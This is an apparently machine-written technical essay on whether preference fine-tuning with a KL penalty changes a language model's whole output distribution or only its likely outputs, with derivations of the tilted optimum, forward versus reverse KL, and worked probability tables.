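# Does preference fine-tuning shape a language model's whole output distribution or only its most likely outputs?

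## Output distributions, preference training and the two KL divergences

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training an AI assistant. Developers take a language model that already produces fluent text and adjust it using comparisons between responses, so that the kind of response people prefer becomes more probable and the kind they reject becomes less probable. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For any prompt, the model assigns some probability to every possible response, and all preference fine-tuning methods change this distribution by moving probability from some responses to others. Users see only a small sample of the distribution, and how much the rest changes along with the part they see is an open question. The answer matters to anyone who samples from a model millions of times or runs it under unusual settings.

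### A probability for every response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

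π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The letter π stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, and the actions are its responses. The softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the distribution always has full support, as Ahmed and Singh note in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026). This means every string of tokens has a positive probability, which fine-tuning can make far smaller but cannot reduce to zero.

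The *mode* is the single most probable response to a prompt. The *bulk* consists of the responses that ordinary sampling produces, and the *tail* consists of responses so improbable that ordinary sampling almost never produces them. The boundary between bulk and tail is imprecise, since a response that doesn't appear in a hundred samples may well appear in a million.

For long texts, the mode is not the response a user usually gets. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives an example in which the leading token has probability 0.45 at every step. Always following the leading token gives the most probable path, but the probability of that path is only 0.45⁷ ≈ 0.0037 after seven steps, or about 1 in 270. After a hundred steps it is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁴. (The paper prints longer odds, 1 in 400 and 1 in 10³⁷, which match a leading probability of 0.42.) The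 same thing happens with a biased coin. If the chance of heads is 70%, the most probable sequence of twenty flips is all heads, but it comes up only 0.08% of the time. Ahmed and Singh calculate that sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together have a probability of more than 53%, because there are so many of them, although each is less probable than the all-heads sequence.

Information theorists call this crowded region the typical set. It contains the outcomes whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy, which is the average negative log-probability over the whole distribution. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on fine-tuning, adds that the mode falls outside the typical set unless the entropy is extremely low. The typical set can also be very large. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from machine-translation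 models and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On held-out sentences, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair. Translation leaves far less freedom than a request for an essay or advice, so 1,000 samples from a chatbot would probably cover less of the total probability.

The mode is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the other outputs. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for the exact mode of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on 1,000 instructions. For 70.7% of them, the most probable response was empty. This can happen without any fault in the model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contain one of ten bad outputs instead. The good abstracts are so numerous that each has a minute probability, so a bad output becomes the mode once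 the bad outputs' combined probability passes about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. At that level, someone sampling from the model would almost certainly never see a bad output. People who ask whether fine-tuning affects "only the most likely outputs" therefore nearly always mean the bulk of the distribution, not the mode.

Tail tokens appear often in sampled text, although any particular tail response is too unlikely to appear in practice. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of implausible tokens at a few percent per step. At 3%, a 500-token response is almost certain to contain at least one. Deployed systems therefore usually trim the distribution before sampling from it. Nucleus sampling, a common method, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95. Many systems also set a *temperature*, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. The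 text users receive therefore usually comes from a modified version of the distribution that training produced.

### From pretraining to preference training

Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text by raising the probability of each token that actually comes next. The resulting *base model* continues a prompt but has no particular tendency to answer it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text, including facts about the calendar of 2009.

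Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. It teaches the model to answer in a conversational format. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 such examples, and the open Tülu 3 recipe (2024) used about a million.

In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate *reward model* to give the preferred response the higher score. The policy then samples responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well and lowers that of responses that score badly. Training of this kind is *on-policy*, because the policy learns from responses it has just sampled. To stop it from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score, developers subtract a penalty for distance from a frozen *reference model*,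 π_ref. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π.

Here r is the reward, KL measures how much two distributions differ (defined below), and β sets the weight of the penalty. When β is small, the objective depends mostly on the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective but drops the reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, with a loss that widens the gap between their log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model.

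Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works like RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checker. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer and returns 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the checker runs unit tests. Laboratories use RLVR mainly to train reasoning models. Although it is not preference training, its results are relevant to preference training because the objective has the same form and only the source of r differs. The results are also easier to interpret, because a checker can mark thousands of samples per prompt. This lets researchers measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Large values of k test low-probability parts of the output distribution that everyday use does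 not reach. For example, a correct solution with p = 0.001 will rarely appear in a single sample, but at k = 1,000 it gives a pass@k of 63%.

Findings from RLVR apply only partly to preference fine-tuning. Lambert reports that many RLVR runs drop the KL penalty (β = 0), so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point. RLVR may also train on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. And a checker marks responses right or wrong, while a reward model grades many acceptable responses on a continuous scale. Findings about which responses the training signal can reach should still transfer fairly well, since both methods learn from sampled responses, but findings about how far probabilities move transfer less reliably.

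The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, and seldom the base model. Parts of the distribution that preference training leaves unchanged may therefore still differ from the base model's, because supervised fine-tuning can change them considerably. When Yoshida and colleagues repeated their search on Alpaca and Guanaco, two fine-tuned descendants of LLaMA-7B, the share of prompts with an empty mode fell from 70.7% to 16% and 7.7%. Comparing a finished chatbot with its base model measures the effects of both stages together. Isolating the effect of preference training requires comparing the chatbot with the reference model.

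### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two are identical. It is also asymmetric, which gives two versions. With p as the fixed distribution and π as the policy, the definitions in Amos (2026), *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*, read:

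forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / π(y)]

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / p(y)]

Forward and reverse KL differ in the order of their arguments, which determines the distribution that weights each logarithm. Forward KL averages over responses from the fixed distribution, p, and reverse KL averages over responses from the policy. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise a forward KL, with the training text as p. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, with the reference model as p.

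A small case makes the difference concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and fine-tuning has moved most of B's probability to A, left C alone and made the rare response D a hundred times rarer. With natural logarithms:

| Response | Reference | Policy | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8999 | −0.294 | +0.529 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.01 | +1.476 | −0.037 |
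| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0001 | +0.046 | −0.0005 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.49 |

Individual terms can be negative, though the sums cannot. Nearly all of the forward KL comes from B, a response the reference often produced and the policy now rarely does. B contributes little to the reverse KL because the policy produces it only once in a hundred draws. The reverse KL comes mainly from A, where the policy has concentrated its probability. If B's probability fell to zero, the forward KL would become infinite, while the reverse KL would stay near 0.5. The probability of D, in the tail, has dropped by 99%, but its term in the reverse KL is only −0.0005, about a thousandth of the total in magnitude. The reverse KL can therefore be small even when the probabilities of rare responses change by large proportions, provided that those responses stay rare.

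The distribution p can also play two different roles, which discussions of KL often conflate. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) distinguish a KL divergence that pulls the policy towards a target from one that penalises change from an earlier policy. The RLHF penalty is of the second kind. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so minimising it alone would leave the policy unchanged.

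### One bell curve, two peaks

Textbooks usually illustrate the two directions by fitting a single bell curve to a fixed distribution with two well-separated peaks. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) works through this case. Minimising forward KL gives the bell curve the mean and variance of the whole distribution, so it covers both peaks and puts a lot of probability in the valley between them. Minimising reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and leaves the other uncovered. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where "mode" means any local peak, not the single most probable response. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on training small language models to imitate larger ones, uses the same picture for a one-peaked student of limited capacity.

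The bell-curve picture does not show that RLHF, with its reverse KL, must collapse a model onto a few favourite responses. The curve settles on one peak because it is too simple to match both. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, has an exact version of this. Let the fixed distribution be a mixture of non-overlapping components, and let the model choose just one of them. The reverse KL of choosing component i is −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is that component's share of the mixture. With shares of 60% and 40%, the reverse KL is 0.51 for the larger component and 0.92 for the smaller, so the best choice is the larger, and the smaller gets no probability. But a model free to reproduce the whole mixture could reach a reverse KL of zero. A sufficiently flexible model has the same best solution under either direction of KL, which is a perfect copy of the fixed distribution.

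Zhang and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment. They trained a neural network with reverse KL on seven clusters of points arranged in a circle, and it covered all seven. To get this result, they had to blur the data heavily at first and then sharpen it, so that distant clusters could influence the training from the start. Flexibility guarantees that a good solution exists but not that training will find it, especially when the policy learns only from its own samples.

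A language model's output distribution already covers many kinds of response to the same prompt, but Lambert points out that the usual intuition about reverse KL assumes a policy with one peak. Chan and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL in small reinforcement-learning problems and found no significant difference when the actions were discrete, as tokens are. Those problems were much smaller than language modeling, so the result is only suggestive. Still, if preference training does narrow a model's output, the direction of the KL penalty is not enough to explain it.

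### Three questions in one

Whether preference fine-tuning shapes the whole distribution is three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether training changes the relative probabilities of likely responses, such as a blunt answer and a warm one. The second is whether it lowers the total probability of unwanted responses. The third is whether it changes the relative probabilities of responses in the tail, which were already rare before training.

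Suppose a reference model gives 1% of its probability to unwanted responses, with 0.9% going to insults and 0.1% to dangerous instructions. Fine-tuning divides both by a hundred. In a million samples, the expected number of unwanted responses falls from 10,000 to 100. This is a large gain in practice, but insults still outnumber dangerous instructions nine to one. A different training run might reach the same total of 100 with the dangerous instructions almost gone, and the two runs would have the same expected score on a test that only counted unwanted responses. Probability can also move within the bulk independently of these changes. In the table above, the shift from B to A could have happened without any change to D.

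The questions also call for different measurements. A few dozen samples per prompt will show a change among likely responses. Estimating the total probability of unwanted responses takes many more samples, or some way to make rare responses appear more often. Relative probabilities inside the tail are the hardest to estimate by sampling. But the model assigns a probability to every string, so researchers with access to its token probabilities can write a response that it would almost never produce and compute how probable it was before and after training.

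## The distribution that reward training with a KL penalty aims at

A measured change in a response's probability is easier to interpret if we know what change perfect training would have produced. The RLHF objective has a single best policy, and a short calculation gives the exact probability that policy assigns to every response, common or rare.

### Deriving the best policy

If β is zero, only the reward counts, and the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it happens even with a perfect reward and good exploration. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective does not determine how the policy should divide its probability among them.

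A positive β removes the ambiguity. For a fixed prompt (x is left out below), the objective written out in full is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm once −β stands in front of the sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it to get the *tilted distribution*:

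π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the denominator with Z · π*(y) and taking Z out of the sum gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Training can therefore improve the objective only by shrinking KL(π ‖ π*), which is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the tilted distribution π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective there equals β · log Z.

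Korbak and colleagues prove this equivalence for β = 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives it for general β and shows that the gradients also match, so each exact gradient step on the objective is a step towards π*. Minimising KL(π ‖ π*) moves the policy towards π*, whereas the KL penalty in the original objective keeps it near its starting point.

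In theory, preference training with a KL penalty specifies a probability for every response, even those nobody will ever sample. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, so does the optimum, π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training models that score reasoning steps, concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only formally, because a positive probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴⁰. The derivation also assumes that the network can represent π* and that training finds it.

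### How rewards change the odds

Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when one response is compared with another:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their analysis on this ratio rule. Under it, the odds of one response over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. Two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

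To see both effects, suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A and B are equally good, but the reference model produces A ten times as often as B. C is mediocre and common, and D is bad and rare.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
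| C | 0.449 | 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.0055 | 1.6 × 10⁻²² |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

At β = 0.1, C falls from nearly half of all responses to about one in 180, and D falls from one in a thousand to about one in 12 million. B gains probability but remains less likely than A. Lowering β further doesn't change this, because the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its top-scoring responses, with their proportions intact. In RLVR, a checker typically gives every correct answer the same reward. With a small positive β, the target is therefore the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions, so a correct but unusual solution stays just as unusual relative to the others.

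A response with a higher reward but a lower probability under the reference model becomes the more probable one only if β is small enough. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The two are equally probable at β = 0.25 / 1.90 ≈ 0.13, the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability. In their simulation, the first response was more probable at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

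The ratio rule also covers whole groups of responses, provided that the reward is constant within each group. In the earlier case, the reference model's unwanted responses are nine parts insults to one part dangerous instructions. If the reward model scores both kinds equally badly, perfect training makes both rarer but keeps the nine-to-one ratio. The ratio changes only if the reward model scores them differently. Every string gets a score, but people have compared only a tiny share of all strings, so in the tail the tilted distribution is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponentiated score that is extrapolated. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models are open to adversarial examples, inputs that receive a score they do not deserve.

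### What it costs to delete a rare response

The penalty gives rare responses very little protection, and the cost of losing them has an exact formula. Let E be a set of responses with total probability p under the reference model. The cheapest way to eliminate E, in reverse KL, is to set its probability to zero and scale up everything else by 1/(1 − p). Every surviving response then has the same ratio to its reference probability, so the average is simple:

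KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log [1/(1 − p)] = −ln(1 − p)

The penalty for deleting an event E of probability p is −ln(1 − p), which is approximately p when p is small. It is 0.69 for deleting half of the distribution, 0.001 for a one-in-a-thousand event, and 0.000001 for a one-in-a-million event. The penalty for making the policy produce only E is −ln p, which is much larger when E is rare (6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand event). A reverse-KL penalty therefore strongly discourages the policy from making a rare event dominant but barely discourages it from deleting one.

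Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution for a chatbot that must never curse. It gives strings with curses probability zero and multiplies the original probabilities of all other strings by the same factor. Sampling from the original model and resampling whenever a response contains a curse produces the same distribution. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) presents this distribution alongside the RLHF target and describes it as the one that satisfies the constraint with the least KL divergence from the original model.

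Whether removing E improves the objective does not depend on how rare E is. If responses in E score Δ less on average than the others, removing them raises the expected reward by pΔ and adds about βp to the KL penalty. The p cancels, so removing E is better than leaving it alone whenever Δ is greater than about β. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of about 0.1 in reward is enough. This is useful if E consists of dangerous instructions, but less welcome if E is a minority dialect or an unusual proof technique that the reward model scores slightly too low.

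The tilted distribution sets an exact probability for each rare response and never reduces one to zero, but the objective provides little incentive to match these probabilities closely. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the best attainable value of the objective is 0.941. A policy that left D at its original 0.001, with A, B and C in the right proportions, would produce D 12,000 times too often. This would lower the objective by β · KL(π ‖ π*) ≈ 0.0008, less than a thousandth of the total. A policy that gave D zero probability would lower it by about 8 × 10⁻⁹. The loss becomes substantial only when the reward gap is very large. If D scored −100 instead of 0, leaving it at 0.001 would lower the objective by about 0.1.

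### Preference collapse

The same exponential effect applies to opinions and tastes on which people differ. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer a to b is exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]. If 60% prefer a, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. When the reference model finds a and b equally probable, the odds at the optimum are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β:

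| Human preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51:49 | 60:40 | 98:2 |
| 60:40 | 60:40 | 98:2 | minority below 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 80:20 | 80:20 | 99.9999:0.0001 | minority below 10⁻⁶⁰ |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1 in RLHF and DPO. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both r and β leaves the optimum unchanged. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a perfectly trained policy with β in this range turns a clear majority preference into a nearly unanimous one. Slocum and colleagues expect the same to happen to synonyms between which people have no strong preference. The ratio rule implies a smaller effect in that case. Equal rewards leave the reference proportions unchanged, and a 51:49 preference becomes only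 60:40 at β = 0.1. But an error of 0.4 in the difference between the reward model's scores for two paraphrases has the same effect as a real 60:40 preference.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *preference collapse*, but mainly attributes it to a different cause, the reference model's bias. Even at β = 1, the optimum matches human preferences between two responses only if the reference model gives both the same probability. If the reference model favours b over a by 99 to 1 and people prefer a by 60 to 40, then a ends up with about 1.5% of their combined probability. A smaller β weakens the effect of the reference model's bias but exaggerates the majority's preference. At β = 0.1, the share of a would be about 37%.

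Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided reference models are by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta. The relative probability of the two responses was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that response length is the cause, because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below one. If they are right, the result is less alarming, because a user's chance of getting a recommendation for tea depends on the total probability of all the answers that recommend it, rather than on any single response. A long answer recommending tea may be far less probable than a short one recommending coffee, but there are many more ways to write a long answer.

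Some flattening of minority views can also be desirable. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and note that much of it is probably random error. A policy that exaggerates the majority's choice filters out such errors, as a majority vote does. But a pairwise comparison looks the same whether the dissenting rater was careless or had a different opinion.

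### Changing the target

If the target itself is too concentrated, better optimisation will not help, and several groups have proposed different targets. Xiao and colleagues look for a penalty under which the optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). They write the objective as the expected value of r(y) + R(π(y)), with R an unknown function, and ask which R has this distribution as its optimum. The conditions for an optimum lead to a differential equation,

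π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0,

whose solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy. The matching regulariser therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one, and the reference model drops out.

When Xiao and colleagues tried this directly, the fine-tuned OPT-1.3B wrote unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344 against about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it is low for fluent text. The model has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so nearly all possible strings are gibberish, and the reward model had not learned how bad they are. In standard RLHF, the reference model makes such strings improbable. Without it, only the reward model's scores can keep them improbable.

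Their repaired version uses the entropy term only for responses whose reference probability is above a threshold and keeps the KL penalty for the rest, so even a method designed to remove the reference model's influence retains it for low-probability responses. They measured the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's preference between them. This mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. However, the output did not become more varied. In the best OPT-1.3B run, entropy was 1.71, compared with 1.85 for standard RLHF, and the responses were about twice as long.

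Soft Preference Learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference model but splits the KL penalty into two terms. The reverse KL equals the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model minus the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy is large when the policy produces text that is improbable under the reference model. Standard RLHF gives both terms the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a separate weight α, and the optimal policy becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). With α = 1, the policy expresses opinions in proportion to how common they are in the population, apart from a weak influence of the reference model. In their experiments, quality declined at high α, and the best results came from values between β and 1.

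Slocum and colleagues also attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which is confusing because raising β brings the optimum closer to the reference model and makes it less concentrated on the top-scoring responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the maximisation of expected reward, which the penalty only opposes, and the derivation above supports that account. Slocum and colleagues do show that a single coefficient cannot control both closeness to the reference model and diversity. As a remedy, the 2026 paper divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

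GX-Chen and colleagues leave the objective alone and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled responses:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
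4. Leave all other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

The added term is larger for responses with lower probability under the reference model. It cancels the reference probability in the tilted distribution, so all good responses have the same target probability. In the four-response example with β = 0.1 and τ = 1, A is the anchor and the reward of B rises from 1 to 1.23. The optimal probabilities of A and B change from 0.904 and 0.090 to about 0.499 each.

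GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in three settings. One was an RLVR task in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to output either 1 or 2 and received a reward of 1 for either number. Under ordinary KL-penalised training, all runs but one produced a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and were correct as often as the ordinary runs. In theory, equal rewards should preserve the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the collapse in the ordinary runs doesn't quite confirm the theory. Unless the reference model almost never wrote a 2, something in the training process must have made these runs favour one number more strongly than the optimal distribution does.

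The test closest to preference training used a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a learned reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and scored the results with a second reward model that had played no part in training:

| Model | Score from second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
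| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the reverse-KL version's gain in diversity is within the noise. Semantic diversity fell under every method. In the third setting, models that write molecules as strings found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average, but broader measures of chemical variety did not consistently improve.

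MARA's target distribution depends heavily on the reward model. It gives any string that scores above the threshold the same probability as the anchor, even if the reference model gives that string a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the high score is a mistake. In practice, the method adjusts only the responses that the policy samples, and the policy is unlikely to sample most such strings.

### Is the optimum what anyone should want?

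Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood of the evidence. They take a reward that is never positive, so that exp(r(y)) can be treated as the probability that y is acceptable. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. RLHF then amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by minimising a reverse KL to it.

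On the Bayesian reading, training with a small β counts the same evidence more than once. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the tenth power, as though ten independent groups of people had reached the same verdict. A 60:40 preference counted ten times becomes 98:2. A strict Bayesian would have no reason to do this, so the reading fits the form of the RLHF objective better than it fits the settings in common use. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

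They argue that RLHF works more because it minimises divergence from a target distribution than because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the KL penalty degrades the text, while methods that minimise divergence from a target do well even without reinforcement learning. On this view, developers should first decide which distribution they want and then look for a way to approximate it.

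Researchers disagree about whether a posterior is the right target. One argument against it is that a decision-maker has no reason to act at random, so if one answer looks best, a model should give it every time. Where variety is useful, as when a user wants ten different story ideas, developers can put it in the reward, for instance by scoring each idea on how much it adds to the previous ones. This specifies the goal better than keeping the model close to web text does. The KL penalty is still useful in practice because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. But on this view, the tilted distribution has no special status, and a policy with almost no entropy may be a success.

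The opposing argument is that rewards are imperfect. No one knows how to write a reward for telling the truth, as opposed to sounding truthful, and a policy that maximises a flawed reward will exploit its flaws. Staying near human text limits the damage, because the reward model then only has to be accurate on text similar to what it has seen. The posterior is also exactly the right target for someone who wants the model to predict what people would write, given that the text is helpful. Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution is useful even where a single best answer exists, as in translation, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty.

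The case for the posterior is weaker for models that act in the world. Korbak and colleagues treat a response as one complete string with no surrounding state, but a model that calls a search engine or talks to a user also receives text it did not write. Each situation then has its own distribution over next actions, and in many situations one action is best. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) criticises the objective on statistical grounds. More preference data should allow a weaker penalty, but the optimum becomes deterministic as β approaches zero, and a fixed β keeps pulling the policy towards the reference model however much data there is. The paper assumes an ideal language model whose probabilities determine what people prefer, and derives a way to recover it from comparisons. One resulting objective is RLHF with an added entropy term, much like the one Xiao and colleagues derived from their differential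 equation.

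## What the direction of the KL divergence changes

The tilted distribution is the optimum for a reverse-KL penalty, and many researchers blame the direction of that penalty for the narrow output of trained models. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the common argument that the reverse KL in RLHF and DPO is mode-seeking, whereas forward KL covers all the modes. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on RLVR, argues that the narrowing follows from the tilted distribution itself, which it says concentrates probability where the reference model already had most of it. The ratio rule contradicts this for equally good answers, whose probabilities stay in the same proportion as in the reference model.

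*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) limits the contrast between the two directions to models that cannot express the target distribution. Whether a language model is one of them depends on which distribution the divergence compares it with.

### The penalty and the distance to the target

Preference training involves two KL divergences. The written objective includes KL(π ‖ π_ref) as a penalty, and training implicitly minimises KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the tilted distribution.

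Changing the penalty changes the optimum, so even a perfectly flexible and perfectly trained model would end up with different probabilities. Changing the measure of distance to the target matters only if the model cannot represent the target or training stops before reaching it. The example of fitting a bell curve to a distribution with two peaks illustrates a model that cannot represent its target, and it does not show what a different penalty would do.

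Lambert argues that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, the opposite of what one would predict from the usual labels. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to new training data, which only requires the policy to cover that data, and the data need not contain the old skills. According to Lambert, covering the new data can pull probability away from those skills, while reinforcement learning can shift one kind of response and leave the others intact.

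### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

Suppose developers replace the usual penalty with β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). The part of this penalty that depends only on the reference model doesn't affect the optimum, so training has to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) + β · Σ π_ref(y) · log π(y)

while the probabilities sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

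r(y) + β · π_ref(y) / π(y) = λ

and therefore

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

All the probabilities are positive only if λ is above the highest reward. As λ rises from there, their sum falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value of λ makes the sum equal one. Because the objective is concave, this solution is the maximum.

In the four-response example, A and B are equally good, C is mediocre and D is bad. At β = 0.1, λ is about 1.06.

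| Response | Reward | Reference | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.901 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.0055 | 0.080 | 0.0089 |
| D | 0 | 0.001 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The forward-KL penalty preserves more variety, leaving C with 8% of the probability instead of about half a percent. But it also leaves D with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is only 11 times lower than before training. The reverse-KL penalty makes D 12,000 times less likely. Only the reward can separate a useful minority style from a dangerous instruction, because the penalty just compares the policy with the reference model. Forward KL weakens the reward's effect on both.

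The difference comes from how the two optima depend on β. With reverse KL, a response's odds fall exponentially with its shortfall in reward. With forward KL, a response whose reward is Δ below the best has a probability of roughly β · π_ref(y)/Δ when β is small, so a tenfold cut in β makes it only about ten times rarer. To push D down to 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ with a forward-KL penalty, developers would need a β of about 0.00008.

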